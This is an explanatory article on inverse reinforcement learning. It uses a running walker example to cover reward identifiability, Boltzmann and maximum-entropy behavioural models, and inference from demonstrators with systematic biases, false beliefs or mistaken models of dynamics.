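# Inferring the goals of imperfect and differing demonstrators with inverse reinforcement learning

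## What does inverse reinforcement learning infer, and from what assumptions?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer the goal of a person, animal or program, called the demonstrator, from its behaviour. IRL methods search for a reward function, which scores states and actions, that would explain the observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Researchers treat the inferred function as a formal stand-in for the demonstrator's goal.

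Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem, though not the name, to 1964, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer of optimal control could work out the costs the controller was minimising. Economists took up a similar problem in the 1970s. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the economists' version, dynamic discrete choice, has since arrived at much the same mathematics. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where a model with 360 million parameters learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

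### The decision problem

Most IRL work models the demonstrator's environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′|s,a), a reward function R(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition function gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and the discount factor reduces the weight of a reward with every step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

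The running example is a walker who reaches a junction each morning. There, the walker can visit the bakery, which ends the outing, or turn into a side street. From the side street, the walker can go on to the library or go home, and either choice ends the outing. The bakery is worth 2 to this walker, the library 3, and everything else 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state is the discounted reward that the demonstrator can expect from there onwards. If the demonstrator acts as well as possible, the values satisfy two equations, in which Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards:

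Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), summing over next states s′

V(s) = the largest Q(s,a) over all actions a

In the side street the best action is to go to the library, so the street has value 3. From the junction that reward is one step away, so it is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than the bakery's 2. The best policy is therefore to take the street and then go to the library. With a discount factor of 0.5, the library would be worth only 1.5 at the junction, and a walker with the same tastes would go to the bakery. An observer who sees someone choose the bakery therefore has to assume something about that person's patience before inferring their preferences.

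### The inverse problem

In 1998, Stuart Russell posed the problem of determining the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, formalised the problem for Markov decision processes and gave the first algorithms for it. They had two uses in mind, teaching a machine a skill by example and finding out what a natural system optimises. Both uses recur in the later literature, and they place different requirements on the inferred reward function.

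Ng and Russell began by describing every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. Suppose that rewards attach to states only, and write R as a list of one number per state. Let P₁ be the table of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's own action and Pₐ the table under some other action a. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative a and in every state,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

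The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state when following the demonstrator's policy. The first bracket compares where the demonstrator's action leads with where an alternative leads, and the condition requires that no alternative leads to states of higher value on average. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives this condition in a few lines from the definition of an optimal action.

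Any constant reward, including zero everywhere, passes this test because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell identified this degeneracy as a key issue. To choose among the rewards that pass, they proposed a heuristic that prefers one that distinguishes the observed policy from other policies as sharply as possible. A linear program can find such a reward, but the heuristic provides no evidence that the demonstrator has the corresponding goal.

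### Three models of how goals produce behaviour

To infer reward from behaviour, an observer needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how reward leads to behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that most current algorithms use one of three behavioural models.

Ng and Russell assume that the demonstrator is optimal, meaning that it takes an action only if no other action has a higher Q(s,a). This assumption rules out mistakes, so if the walker goes to the bakery even once in a hundred mornings, the observer must conclude that the bakery and the side street are exactly equally good.

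Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes but makes costly ones rare:

π(a|s) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s,b)), summing over all actions b

The number β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the behaviour approaches optimality. With β = 1, the walker takes the side street on only 67% of mornings because the two options differ in value by just 0.7. Once on that street, the walker goes on to the library 95% of the time because the gap is 3.

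Maximum causal entropy builds the randomness into the objective. The demonstrator chooses the policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of R(s,a) + α H, where H is the entropy of the policy in the current state (a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices) and α is a weight. The resulting policy has the same exponential form, with a "soft" value in place of the ordinary one:

π(a|s) = exp(Qsoft(s,a)/α) / Σ exp(Qsoft(s,b)/α)

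Qsoft(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) Vsoft(s′), where Vsoft(s) = α log Σ exp(Qsoft(s,b)/α)

For the walker with α = 1, the soft value of the side street is log(e³ + e⁰), or about 3.05, and the probability of taking the street rises slightly, to 68%. The two models differ only slightly here, but they differ more when one route keeps many acceptable options open. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator values each action as if all its later choices will be optimal, even though it sometimes makes mistakes. A maximum-entropy demonstrator allows for randomness in its later choices, so it may take a suboptimal action more often than the optimal one. Skalse and Abate defend this idea with the example of a traveller who sometimes misses connections, and who may sensibly prefer a slower direct train to a faster route with several changes.

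The randomness in both formulas can be interpreted in more than one way. In the usual machine-learning reading of Boltzmann rationality, the walker who ends up at the bakery has made a mistake. Economists derive the same exponential formula without assuming any mistakes. As Rawat and Rust explain, they suppose that each option carries an extra reward that the walker can see and the observer cannot (some mornings the walker is hungry), and that the walker always takes the best option. If those hidden rewards follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice probabilities are identical to those under maximum causal entropy. The same behaviour has a 32% error rate under the first interpretation and 0% under the second, so whether a demonstrator counts as imperfect depends on what the reward function is assumed to leave out.

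### How the algorithms fit a reward

Bayesian IRL treats the reward as an unknown quantity with a probability distribution. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a prior distribution over reward functions, use the Boltzmann formula for the probability of each observed action under each candidate reward, and apply Bayes' theorem:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × the product of π(a|s) over all observed choices, with π computed from R

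Suppose that the walker takes the side street on seven mornings out of ten, and that an observer, setting β = 1, compares two hypotheses: the bakery is worth 2 and the library 3, or the reverse. The walker would take the street with a probability of 67% each morning under the first hypothesis and 23% under the second. The ten observed choices are therefore about 134 times as probable under the first. Real problems have far too many candidate rewards to enumerate, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from the distribution by a random walk through the space of rewards, recomputing the optimal policy only when a step changes it. An observer who needs a single answer can take the average of the samples, which minimises the expected squared error. The policy that is optimal for that average reward also minimises the expected loss from acting on an uncertain goal.

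Their approach, Bayesian IRL, does not need an infallible demonstrator. They tested it on a learning program stopped before it reached its best policy and on a planner that looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. In random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states, Bayesian IRL came closer than Ng and Russell's algorithm to both the true reward and the best achievable policy. Both demonstrators were programs designed to fall a little short of optimal, so the experiment is a poor guide to human error. The method assumes that the demonstrator is trying to maximise the reward and that the policy does not change over time.

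*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced a method for modelling real driving and navigation from noisy, imperfect data. The analyst first chooses features, such as distance, tolls or (for the walker) visits to the library, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Many policies would produce the same average features as the demonstrator. The method selects the most random of these, to avoid assuming any pattern that the data do not require. The original version measured the randomness of whole trajectories. In an uncertain environment, this includes luck as well as the demonstrator's choices, which biases the model towards risk. The later causal version counts only the randomness of the choices. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described this version as the most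 popular formulation of IRL at the time.

In practice the algorithm is a loop. It guesses a set of weights, computes the soft values and the policy that follow, and works out how often that policy would encounter each feature. It then shifts each weight by an amount proportional to

(the demonstrator's discounted feature count) − (the model's discounted feature count)

If the simulated walker reaches the library less often than the real one, the library's weight goes up. This adjustment repeats until the simulated and real counts match. The resulting weights also maximise the likelihood of the observed choices, so maximising entropy and maximising likelihood give the same estimate. Rawat and Rust report that the 2008 model was nearly 80% accurate on held-out routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers.

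### Why even a perfect demonstrator leaves the reward ambiguous

An observer with unlimited data cannot uniquely determine the reward, even if they know every action probability exactly, the environment, the discount factor and the correct behavioural model.

The mildest ambiguity is the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Under Boltzmann rationality with a known β, doubling does change behaviour (the walker would take the side street 80% of the time instead of 67%). But halving β cancels the change, so an observer who does not know β cannot tell whether the walker has strong preferences or chooses with little randomness. Assuming optimality leaves much more than scale undetermined. If the walker always takes the side street and goes on to the library, any library reward above 2.22 explains this behaviour, whether it is 3 or 300.

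Potential-based shaping is less obvious and does more damage. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path the added terms cancel, apart from one that depends only on the starting state, so they do not change how policies compare. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping always preserves the optimal policies. For the walker, let Φ be 3 in the side street and 0 everywhere else. Turning into the street is now worth 2.7, visiting the library 0 and going home −3. A walker with these rewards enjoys the street for its own sake, is indifferent to the library and dislikes going home, yet behaves exactly like the first. However long a Bayesian observer watches, the odds between the two walkers' rewards stay the same as in the prior.

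Cao and colleagues worked out the full extent of the problem for maximum-entropy demonstrators. Take any policy π that gives every action some chance, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. The reward

f(s,a) = α log π(a|s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) + v(s)

then produces exactly that policy, and v turns out to be its soft value function. Every reward that fits has this form. Counting makes the result plausible: with n states and k actions there are n × k rewards to find, but the action probabilities in each state sum to one and so supply only n × (k − 1) facts, leaving n numbers free. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general state and action spaces, where the same shaping ambiguity remains, along with arbitrary changes to the reward on events that have probability zero.

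Setting v to zero and α to 1 gives a simple estimator, r(s,a) = log π(a|s). The logarithm of how often the demonstrator takes each action in a state is then a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly, and this holds for any such policy, sensible or not. Rawat and Rust use the estimator as a warning, because it differs from the true reward by a term that captures the demonstrator's view of the future: log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s), where V is the soft value. For the maximum-entropy walker, it assigns −0.39 to the side street, −1.13 to the bakery and −0.05 to the library. The walker therefore seems nearly indifferent to the library, which was the whole reason for taking the street, while the street looks attractive in itself. Cao and colleagues point out that assuming a constant value function amounts to treating the demonstrator as myopic, someone who wants each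 step for its own sake.

According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), the usual response is to add assumptions until only one reward remains. Economists often fix the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. An analyst who sets the side street and the trip home to zero recovers the walker's rewards of 2 and 3 exactly. Setting the trip home to −3 instead fits the behaviour just as perfectly, but leads the analyst to conclude that the library is worth nothing.

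### Four meanings of "recover"

In papers on inverse reinforcement learning, "recovering a reward" can mean at least four things. The strictest is that the learned reward equals the true one on every transition. A looser standard is recovering the equivalence class, meaning that the learned reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true one, though the numbers may differ. A still looser standard requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policy. The fourth is that the learned reward still leads to the right choices after the transitions or the discount factor change.

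Skalse and Abate proved which of these are attainable with unlimited data and a correct behavioural model.

| Meaning of "recover" | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann or maximum-entropy demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | No | No |
| Equivalence class (same ranking of policies) | No, except in trivial cases | Yes |
| Right optimal policy | Yes, if the data show every optimal action | Yes |
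| Correct behaviour in a changed environment | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

One consequence is that a demonstrator's errors help inference, because they show how much worse the inferior options are, whereas flawless choices show only which option is best. This benefit depends on the errors following the assumed formula, and a later section discusses how far they can depart from it.

The last row matters most for anyone who wants to know what a person values. If roadworks turn the side street into a dead end, the maximum-entropy walker has nothing to gain there and goes to the bakery on 88% of mornings. An observer using the log-policy reward still assigns −0.39 to the street and −1.13 to the bakery, and so predicts that the walker will enter the dead end on 68% of mornings.

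Recording rewards by next state as well as by action makes shaping harmless under any transitions, but it leaves another ambiguity. Nobody ever saw the walker go from the junction into a dead end, so the data place no limit on the reward for that move. Skalse and Abate show that this problem is general. If the transitions change in even one state, some rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well are as far apart in the new environment as the paper's measure of distance allows. That measure tracks the worst-case regret, which is the reward lost by following one policy instead of a better one. Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. At γ = 0.5 the walker actually prefers the bakery, but the shaped reward, with its 2.7 for the street, still favours the street. A later section examines how observing the same person in several environments can narrow the ambiguity.

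### Copying behaviour and inferring intentions

IRL can still be a good way to copy someone. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never find that reward. If the true reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's total reward depends only on how much of each feature it collects. An imitator that reaches the bakery and the library as often and as promptly as the walker therefore earns the same total, whatever the weights are, even if it has inferred the wrong reward.

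An imitator of this kind also copies the walker's mistakes. Doing better than the demonstrator, or helping them, requires identifying which parts of the behaviour served the goal, so the reward itself matters. It also matters for predicting behaviour under new conditions. Rawat and Rust cite a study of Denmark's car market, where taxes on new cars had been high for so long that past data contained almost no evidence of how people would respond to a cut. The researchers estimated preferences first and computed the response from them. If they had used a log-policy reward to represent those preferences, the model would have fitted the old market perfectly but given no sound basis for forecasting the market after a tax cut.

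Rawat and Rust also report a clearer case from robotics. Researchers trained a simulated four-legged "ant" by imitation and then disabled two of its legs. It failed completely, but an agent whose training separated the reward from the shaping terms learned to crawl.

### Demonstrators who err and demonstrators who differ

So far, we have considered one walker with one goal. Real data differ from this in two ways that are easy to confuse. A suboptimal demonstrator doesn't always act in line with their own goal. For example, the walker may want to reach the library but turn towards the bakery out of habit, or because they wrongly believe the library is shut. Heterogeneous demonstrators differ from each other in goal, skill or strategy, though each may be acting well, and a group of demonstrators can be both heterogeneous and suboptimal.

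A single noisy demonstrator and a group of demonstrators with different goals can produce identical records. Suppose an observer sees people choose the side street on 67% of mornings and does not know who was walking on which day. A single Boltzmann-rational walker with a mild preference for the library would produce that figure, and so would a town in which two in three people always want the library and the rest always want the bakery. In both cases, an algorithm that assumes one reward with β = 1 infers that the street is better than the bakery by 0.7, which is correct for the single walker but not for anyone in the town.

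Multi-modal reward models are meant for cases like the town, where demonstrators have different goals. "Multi-modal" here has its statistical sense of having several modes, not the sense of combining text and images. Each mode is a distinct goal or kind of behaviour in the data, and the model represents several reward functions, or a distribution over them, instead of one. Ramachandran and Amir use the word differently when they observe that the posterior distribution in Bayesian IRL is typically multimodal. Each peak in that posterior is a rival explanation of a single demonstrator, and at most one of them is right, whereas the town contains both library-goers and bakery-goers.

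## What goes wrong when a demonstrator's mistakes are systematic?

Random mistakes do little harm to the inferred ranking of a demonstrator's options. Suppose that a walker chooses between two routes to work, taking A on 80% of mornings and B on 20%. If each route simply has a reward, R_A or R_B, Boltzmann rationality ties the difference between them to the two frequencies:

β(R_A − R_B) = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

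As before, an observer who does not know β cannot tell how strong the preference is. But with any positive β, the observer still infers that A has the higher reward, and that ranking is correct if the mornings on B were accidents.

Now suppose that route A passes the bakery. The walker is trying to give up pastries and would rather take B, but gives in on 80% of mornings. The record is the same as before, so the observer again concludes that A is better, this time wrongly. Giving in is a systematic error, meaning a mistake that recurs in a pattern, and more data only makes the observer more certain of the wrong answer. Suppose β = 1 and the observer is deciding whether A is better by 1.39 or B is better by 1.39. Each morning on A multiplies the odds for the first hypothesis by four, and each morning on B divides them by four. If the odds start even, then after ten typical mornings, eight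 on A and two on B, they are 4,096 to 1 in favour of the wrong hypothesis. After a hundred they are about 10³⁶ to 1.

Inverse reinforcement learning that assumes Boltzmann rationality leads to the right optimal policies only if the demonstrator takes the best actions most often. This is a theorem from Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, as summarised by Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) in *Supervised Reward Inference*.

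Errors that fade with practice are less of a problem than the tempted walker's, which persist however long we watch. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers a demonstrator who is still finding out what they like and whose average loss per step shrinks towards zero. An observer who assumes that the learner's latest choice is the best one can identify the best action almost as fast as the learner does. No method is guaranteed to recover the sizes of the rewards from such a learner, although this becomes possible if the learner settles into Boltzmann-rational choice.

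### Temptation and procrastination

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, include temptation in their model of behaviour. They use hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply value falls. With k = 1 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so a person takes $100 today. The same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but switches to the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives, a reversal that a constant discount factor γ cannot produce.

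People who discount this way may or may not foresee the reversal. Evans and colleagues call a planner Naive if it assumes its later choices will follow its present preferences, and Sophisticated if it predicts those choices correctly.

A diner with k = 1 passes a donut shop on the way to a vegetarian cafe. A donut gives 10 when eaten and −10 one step later, for a total of 0. The cafe is three steps beyond the donut shop and gives nothing on arrival but 20 one step later. From five steps before the donut shop, the donut is worth 10/6 − 10/7, or about 0.24, and the cafe is worth 20/10 = 2, so the diner heads for the cafe. At the shop's door, the donut is worth 10 − 10/2 = 5 and the cafe only 20/5 = 4. A Naive diner goes in and eats the donut, while a Sophisticated diner foresees giving in and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

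The path therefore contains information that the final choice lacks. An observer who knows everything about the Naive diner except the cafe's delayed reward can infer that this reward is above 2.4, because the diner set off towards the cafe, and below 25, because the diner stopped for the donut. In the map that Evans and colleagues used, an identical donut shop stood nearer the start, so someone who simply wanted a donut would have had no reason to take the diner's path.

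Their algorithm infers the diner's bias along with the diner's preferences. It starts with a prior over the diner's rewards, beliefs, discount rate, level of random noise and type (Naive, Sophisticated or not discounting at all). For each combination, it computes the probability of the observed path and applies Bayes' theorem. Given the Naive path, it infers that either the diner's choices are very noisy or the diner is Naive and moderately prefers the cafe.

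In a further test, the diner ate at the donut shop twice and took the long way round to the cafe once. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the cafe. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the cafe visit as noise. Evans and colleagues showed the same three episodes to 50 people, and 54% (±7 points) inferred a preference for the cafe. That is too close to an even split to show that people generally reason this way. In another experiment, 120 people who had already seen the diner choose the cafe twice rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the two paths. These experiments compare the algorithm with human judgement, not with anyone's actual preferences, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a different standard is needed.

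Steinhardt and Evans applied the same approach to procrastination. Their simulated worker, Alice, has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. A rational worker would do it on the first day or never. After six days of delay, a model that allowed only for random noise assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task. When she finally did it, the estimate returned to roughly its starting value, because the model now treated the whole sequence as noise. A model that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

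A model can predict behavior well and still be wrong about the person's goal. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly, so it can fit better than a model that has the right goal but a small flaw.

Choices made in advance provide better evidence of a demonstrator's goals. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* models a dieter choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie as a conflict between a fast, impulsive system and a slow, deliberate one. The impulsive system values the donut at 1 and the kale at 0, while the deliberate one values them at −1 and 1. Overriding the impulse carries a penalty of ψ times the reward that the impulsive system gives up. When eating immediately, the dieter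 chooses kale only if 1 − ψ is at least −1, which means ψ is at most 2. When the dieter orders for tomorrow, the impulsive system discounts its rewards more steeply than the deliberate system does. With daily discount factors of 0.6 and 0.99, the limit on ψ rises to 3.3. A dieter with ψ = 3 therefore eats donuts today and orders kale for tomorrow, which no single reward function with a constant discount factor can explain. An assistant that assumes the dieter is rational can infer the wrong goal and suggest changes that leave the dieter worse off.

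An analyst who calls the donut a mistake is making a judgement that cannot be drawn from the data alone. The two-system model makes this judgement by treating the deliberate system's reward as the person's true goal. Under hyperbolic discounting, the analyst has to decide whether to count the person's preferences at the start of the walk or those at the shop door.

### False beliefs about the facts

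Someone who walks to a cafe that has already closed probably wanted a drink. Steinhardt and Evans point out that an algorithm that assumes the person knew it was closed would have to infer another motive, such as a fondness for walking.

The preference an observer should infer from a choice depends on what the demonstrator believed. Suppose a diner can go straight to a cafe worth 2, or take a detour worth −1 past a noodle shop worth N and continue to the cafe if the noodle shop is closed. The noodle shop is closed, but the diner thinks it is open with probability q. The detour is worthwhile to the diner if q(N − 2) > 1. A diner who is 90% sure the shop is open will take the detour if N is above 3.1, whereas one who thinks it 10% likely needs N to be above 12. An observer who assumes the diner knows the shop is closed sets q to zero, and then no value of N explains the detour.

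Evans and colleagues handle this by representing the diner's beliefs as probabilities, updating them as the diner observes the world, and inferring the initial beliefs along with the rewards. When the noodle shop on their map was closed, the path that had looked like a Sophisticated diner avoiding donuts could also be explained by a diner who wanted noodles and did not know about the closure. They asked 71 people to explain one of two such paths in their own words. For both paths, the algorithm and the participants agreed on the three most plausible types of explanation, and favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over time inconsistency. Time inconsistency fits such a path only if the rewards lie in a narrow range, so a Bayesian model gives it less weight.

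With beliefs about the future, an observer may need to know the direction of the error. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives the example of a graduate student who loses sleep to meet a deadline and then misses it. Perhaps the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or perhaps the student overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. An assumption of random noise cannot distinguish the two. The knowledge that people usually underestimate how long tasks take does, but it has to come from outside the data on this one student. (A later section covers attempts to learn such biases from behaviour.)

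Some distortions of perception cannot be detected from choices alone. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a person who learns by trial which of several options pays off, while an observer sees the choices but not the outcomes. Suppose that one cafe is good on 70% of visits and another on 50%, and that the person remembers 90% of good visits and 30% of bad visits as good. The cafes then seem good to this person on 72% and 60% of visits. Biechy and colleagues prove that the person behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose cafes really are good on 72% and 60% of visits, so no amount of observation can distinguish the two.

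Confirmation bias works differently because it depends on what the person already believes. In Biechy and colleagues' model, the more a person expects an option to succeed, the more likely they are to see a failure as a success, and they may stay with an inferior option forever. An observer who can intervene could expose this bias by making the chosen option fail repeatedly, since only an unbiased person would give it up. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether passive observation could ever reveal the bias.

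### A wrong model of how actions work

A demonstrator may also know the relevant facts but misjudge what their own actions will do. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) models such a person as acting nearly optimally in the world they imagine, where the transition probabilities differ from the real ones.

One of their simulated users steers a point across a square of side 1 towards a small target, and believes that each key press moves the point by 0.01. The point actually has inertia, so each press changes its speed by 0.01 per step. If the target is 0.5 away, the point jumps over it on the eleventh step, moving at 0.11 per step. Even if the user immediately reverses, the point travels another 0.66 before it stops, which takes it out of the square. An observer who assumes that the user understands inertia would have to explain leaving the square as something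 the user wanted.

Reddy and colleagues first recover the imagined dynamics by observing the user on training tasks whose rewards R₁, R₂ and so on are known. They search for the transition function T that makes the observed actions most probable. They model the actions with the maximum causal entropy formula, using T in place of the real transition probabilities.

With only one training task, a T that predicts that every action leads straight to the goal could fit almost any behaviour. Training on several tasks rules this out because the same T has to fit behaviour aimed at different goals. A second safeguard is to restrict T to next states that some action could really produce. The observers can then use T in place of the real dynamics when they run ordinary IRL on a new task with an unknown reward.

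For the user who ignored inertia, the algorithm recovered the mistaken belief from 1,000 demonstrations on each of 49 tasks. Reddy and colleagues then tested reward inference on a grid of 49 squares with a user whose direction keys were scrambled, so that "left" might move the user down. Standard maximum-entropy IRL failed to learn the reward on its own, but succeeded when given the dynamics their algorithm had learned. A method that estimated the reward and the imagined dynamics together, without training tasks whose rewards were known, did better than chance but much worse than their method.

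They also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players' actions made more sense in a slower version of the game than in the real one, as though the players underestimated gravity. An assistance program used the slower version to work out where a player expected each key press to take the craft, and chose the real action that came closest to taking it there. With this help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. Their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

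This is good evidence that the learned model is useful, but weaker evidence that it describes what the players believed, because a slower game would also suit someone who understood the physics but had slow reactions. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may plan with a simplified model because an accurate one takes too much effort. The players' goal was known, so only the simulated users provide evidence that the method can recover an unknown reward.

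### Objects the demonstrator overlooks

A driver who knows that ice is slippery may still fail to notice it. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who picks a set C of objects to consider and then plans as if nothing else were there. The probability of picking a set is proportional to

exp(V(s, π_C) − |C| + H_λ(s,C))

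The first term is the actual reward of the resulting plan, the second subtracts 1 for each object considered, and H adds a bias λ for each object of a given type. Suppose that noticing a patch of ice increases the plan's reward by 8. An unbiased driver almost always notices it, because the net gain is 7. With a bias of −10, the total falls to −3, and the driver notices the ice only 5% of the time.

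Banerjee and colleagues assume that the reward is known and infer the biases from the driver's path, adding up the probability of that path over every set of objects the driver might have considered. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases towards ice, traffic cones and parked cars, each making 125 journeys. The estimates were accurate for ice and cones but less reliable for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries a penalty of 100, so a driver with a bias of −50 against noticing parked cars still notices the ones that matter and behaves much like a driver with no bias.

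The team tested whether ordinary IRL could explain the same driving with a suitable reward. They gave it 100 journeys by a driver inclined to ignore ice, and let it fit a bonus for driving on ice, two kinds of random noise and the discount factor. The driver crossed two icy patches about equally often. The fitted model mostly crossed only the first, behaved more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the destination. At least in this scenario, which the researchers had picked to demonstrate the point, a bonus for driving on ice did not reproduce the effects of inattention well.

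They then used ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic, to generate journeys for 215 simulated drivers with biases based on the position and motion of other vehicles. For each driver, 80 journeys of nine seconds each, or 12 minutes of driving, were enough to recover these biases reliably. The surrounding cars followed recorded human paths, but a trained program drove the car under study, so the method has not yet been tested on human inattention. It also assumes that the driver chooses what to consider once, at the start, and ignores everything else. In a similar simulated test, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (*More than Irrational*, 2026) recovered the limits of a navigator's memory from fewer than 100 observed steps.

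### Why a known bias can reveal more than perfect choice

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared many kinds of error by changing one part of the equation for optimal values at a time. Changing the transition probabilities produced optimism or an illusion of control, changing the rewards produced loss aversion, and changing the discounting produced short-sightedness. They then simulated demonstrators with each bias and performed exact Bayesian inference with the correct behavioural model.

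In 20 random decision problems, each with 64 candidate reward functions, every type of error except loss aversion had at least one setting that led to better inference than rational behaviour did. The researchers had expected perfectly rational demonstrators to be the most informative. Optimism led to the best inference. Many other settings made inference worse, especially extreme ones, so the result does not mean that bias generally helps.

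The explanation is that behaviour is informative only if it would have been different under a different reward. Chan and colleagues measure this with mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the reward that comes from knowing the policy:

I(θ; policy) = H(θ) − H(θ | policy)

Here θ is the unknown reward and H is entropy. Random errors can raise this figure because their frequency indicates how much better the best option is. If one option is worth 1, 2 or 3 and the other is worth 0, a perfect chooser always takes the first, whereas a Boltzmann-rational chooser with β = 1 takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, respectively.

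Systematic errors can have the same effect without any randomness. In one grid, a rational agent standing next to a dangerous hole moves away from it regardless of the rewards elsewhere. An optimist underestimates the danger and goes straight for the larger reward, so the observer learns where that reward is.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation, where a car had to merge between two slower ones. They tried four weights on keeping to a target speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four weights. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead also merged when the weight was low, but left the road to overtake when it was high.

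| Planning horizon | Information gained about the reward | Similarity of inferred and true reward (1 = same direction) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.696 | 0.999 |
| 5 steps | 0.562 | 0.940 |
| 7 steps | 0.004 | 0.350 |

Identifying one of four equally likely weights takes 1.386 nats of information. The shortest horizon provided about half of that, equivalent to narrowing four candidates to two, and the longest provided almost none. The similarity figures come from a separate algorithm that began its search at the true reward, so they probably overstate its performance.

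All these gains depend on modelling the bias correctly. When Chan and colleagues assumed Boltzmann rationality for every demonstrator, inference was sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. In one grid, a short-sighted agent went to a nearby reward because a larger one lay beyond its planning horizon. Under the Boltzmann model, this choice was evidence that the distant reward was not much larger.

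Adjusting β does not solve the problem. In the route example, a lower β increases the inferred preference for the bakery route, and no positive β reverses it. Letting β vary with the situation is still too coarse, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns human feedback used to train language models. If β is low whenever a question tends to trigger a bias, the method also discounts the answers of people who avoided the bias.

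In many of the simulations by Chan and colleagues, knowing the type of a demonstrator's bias but not its strength gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and steep discounting, gave better results than ignoring short-sightedness. But learning more from a biased demonstrator than from a rational one required a precise model of the bias. They simulated all the demonstrators because, with real people, they would have had no independent record of the true reward to check against.

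## How accurate must the assumed model of the demonstrator be?

No behavioural model describes people perfectly, so the practical question is whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward or can ruin the inference. Skalse and Abate reach mostly discouraging conclusions, while a group at the University of California, Berkeley reaches more hopeful ones.

### When a wrong model still gives a good reward

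Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model as a function that turns a reward into a policy. Let f be the function that the observer assumes and g the one that actually governs the demonstrator. A demonstrator with reward R follows the policy g(R). Given unlimited data, the observer learns this policy exactly and settles on a reward R̂ that would produce it under the assumed model:

f(R̂) = g(R)

The model f is robust to misspecification with g if, for every possible R, every R̂ that solves this equation is close enough to R. To exclude uninteresting cases, the definition also requires that f and g differ, that f gives a good enough reward when it is correct, and that g never produces behaviour that is impossible under f.

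"Close enough" can mean that R̂ and R have the same optimal policies. A stricter standard requires R̂ and R to rank all policies in the same order. The stricter standard matters when a planner cannot find the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones.

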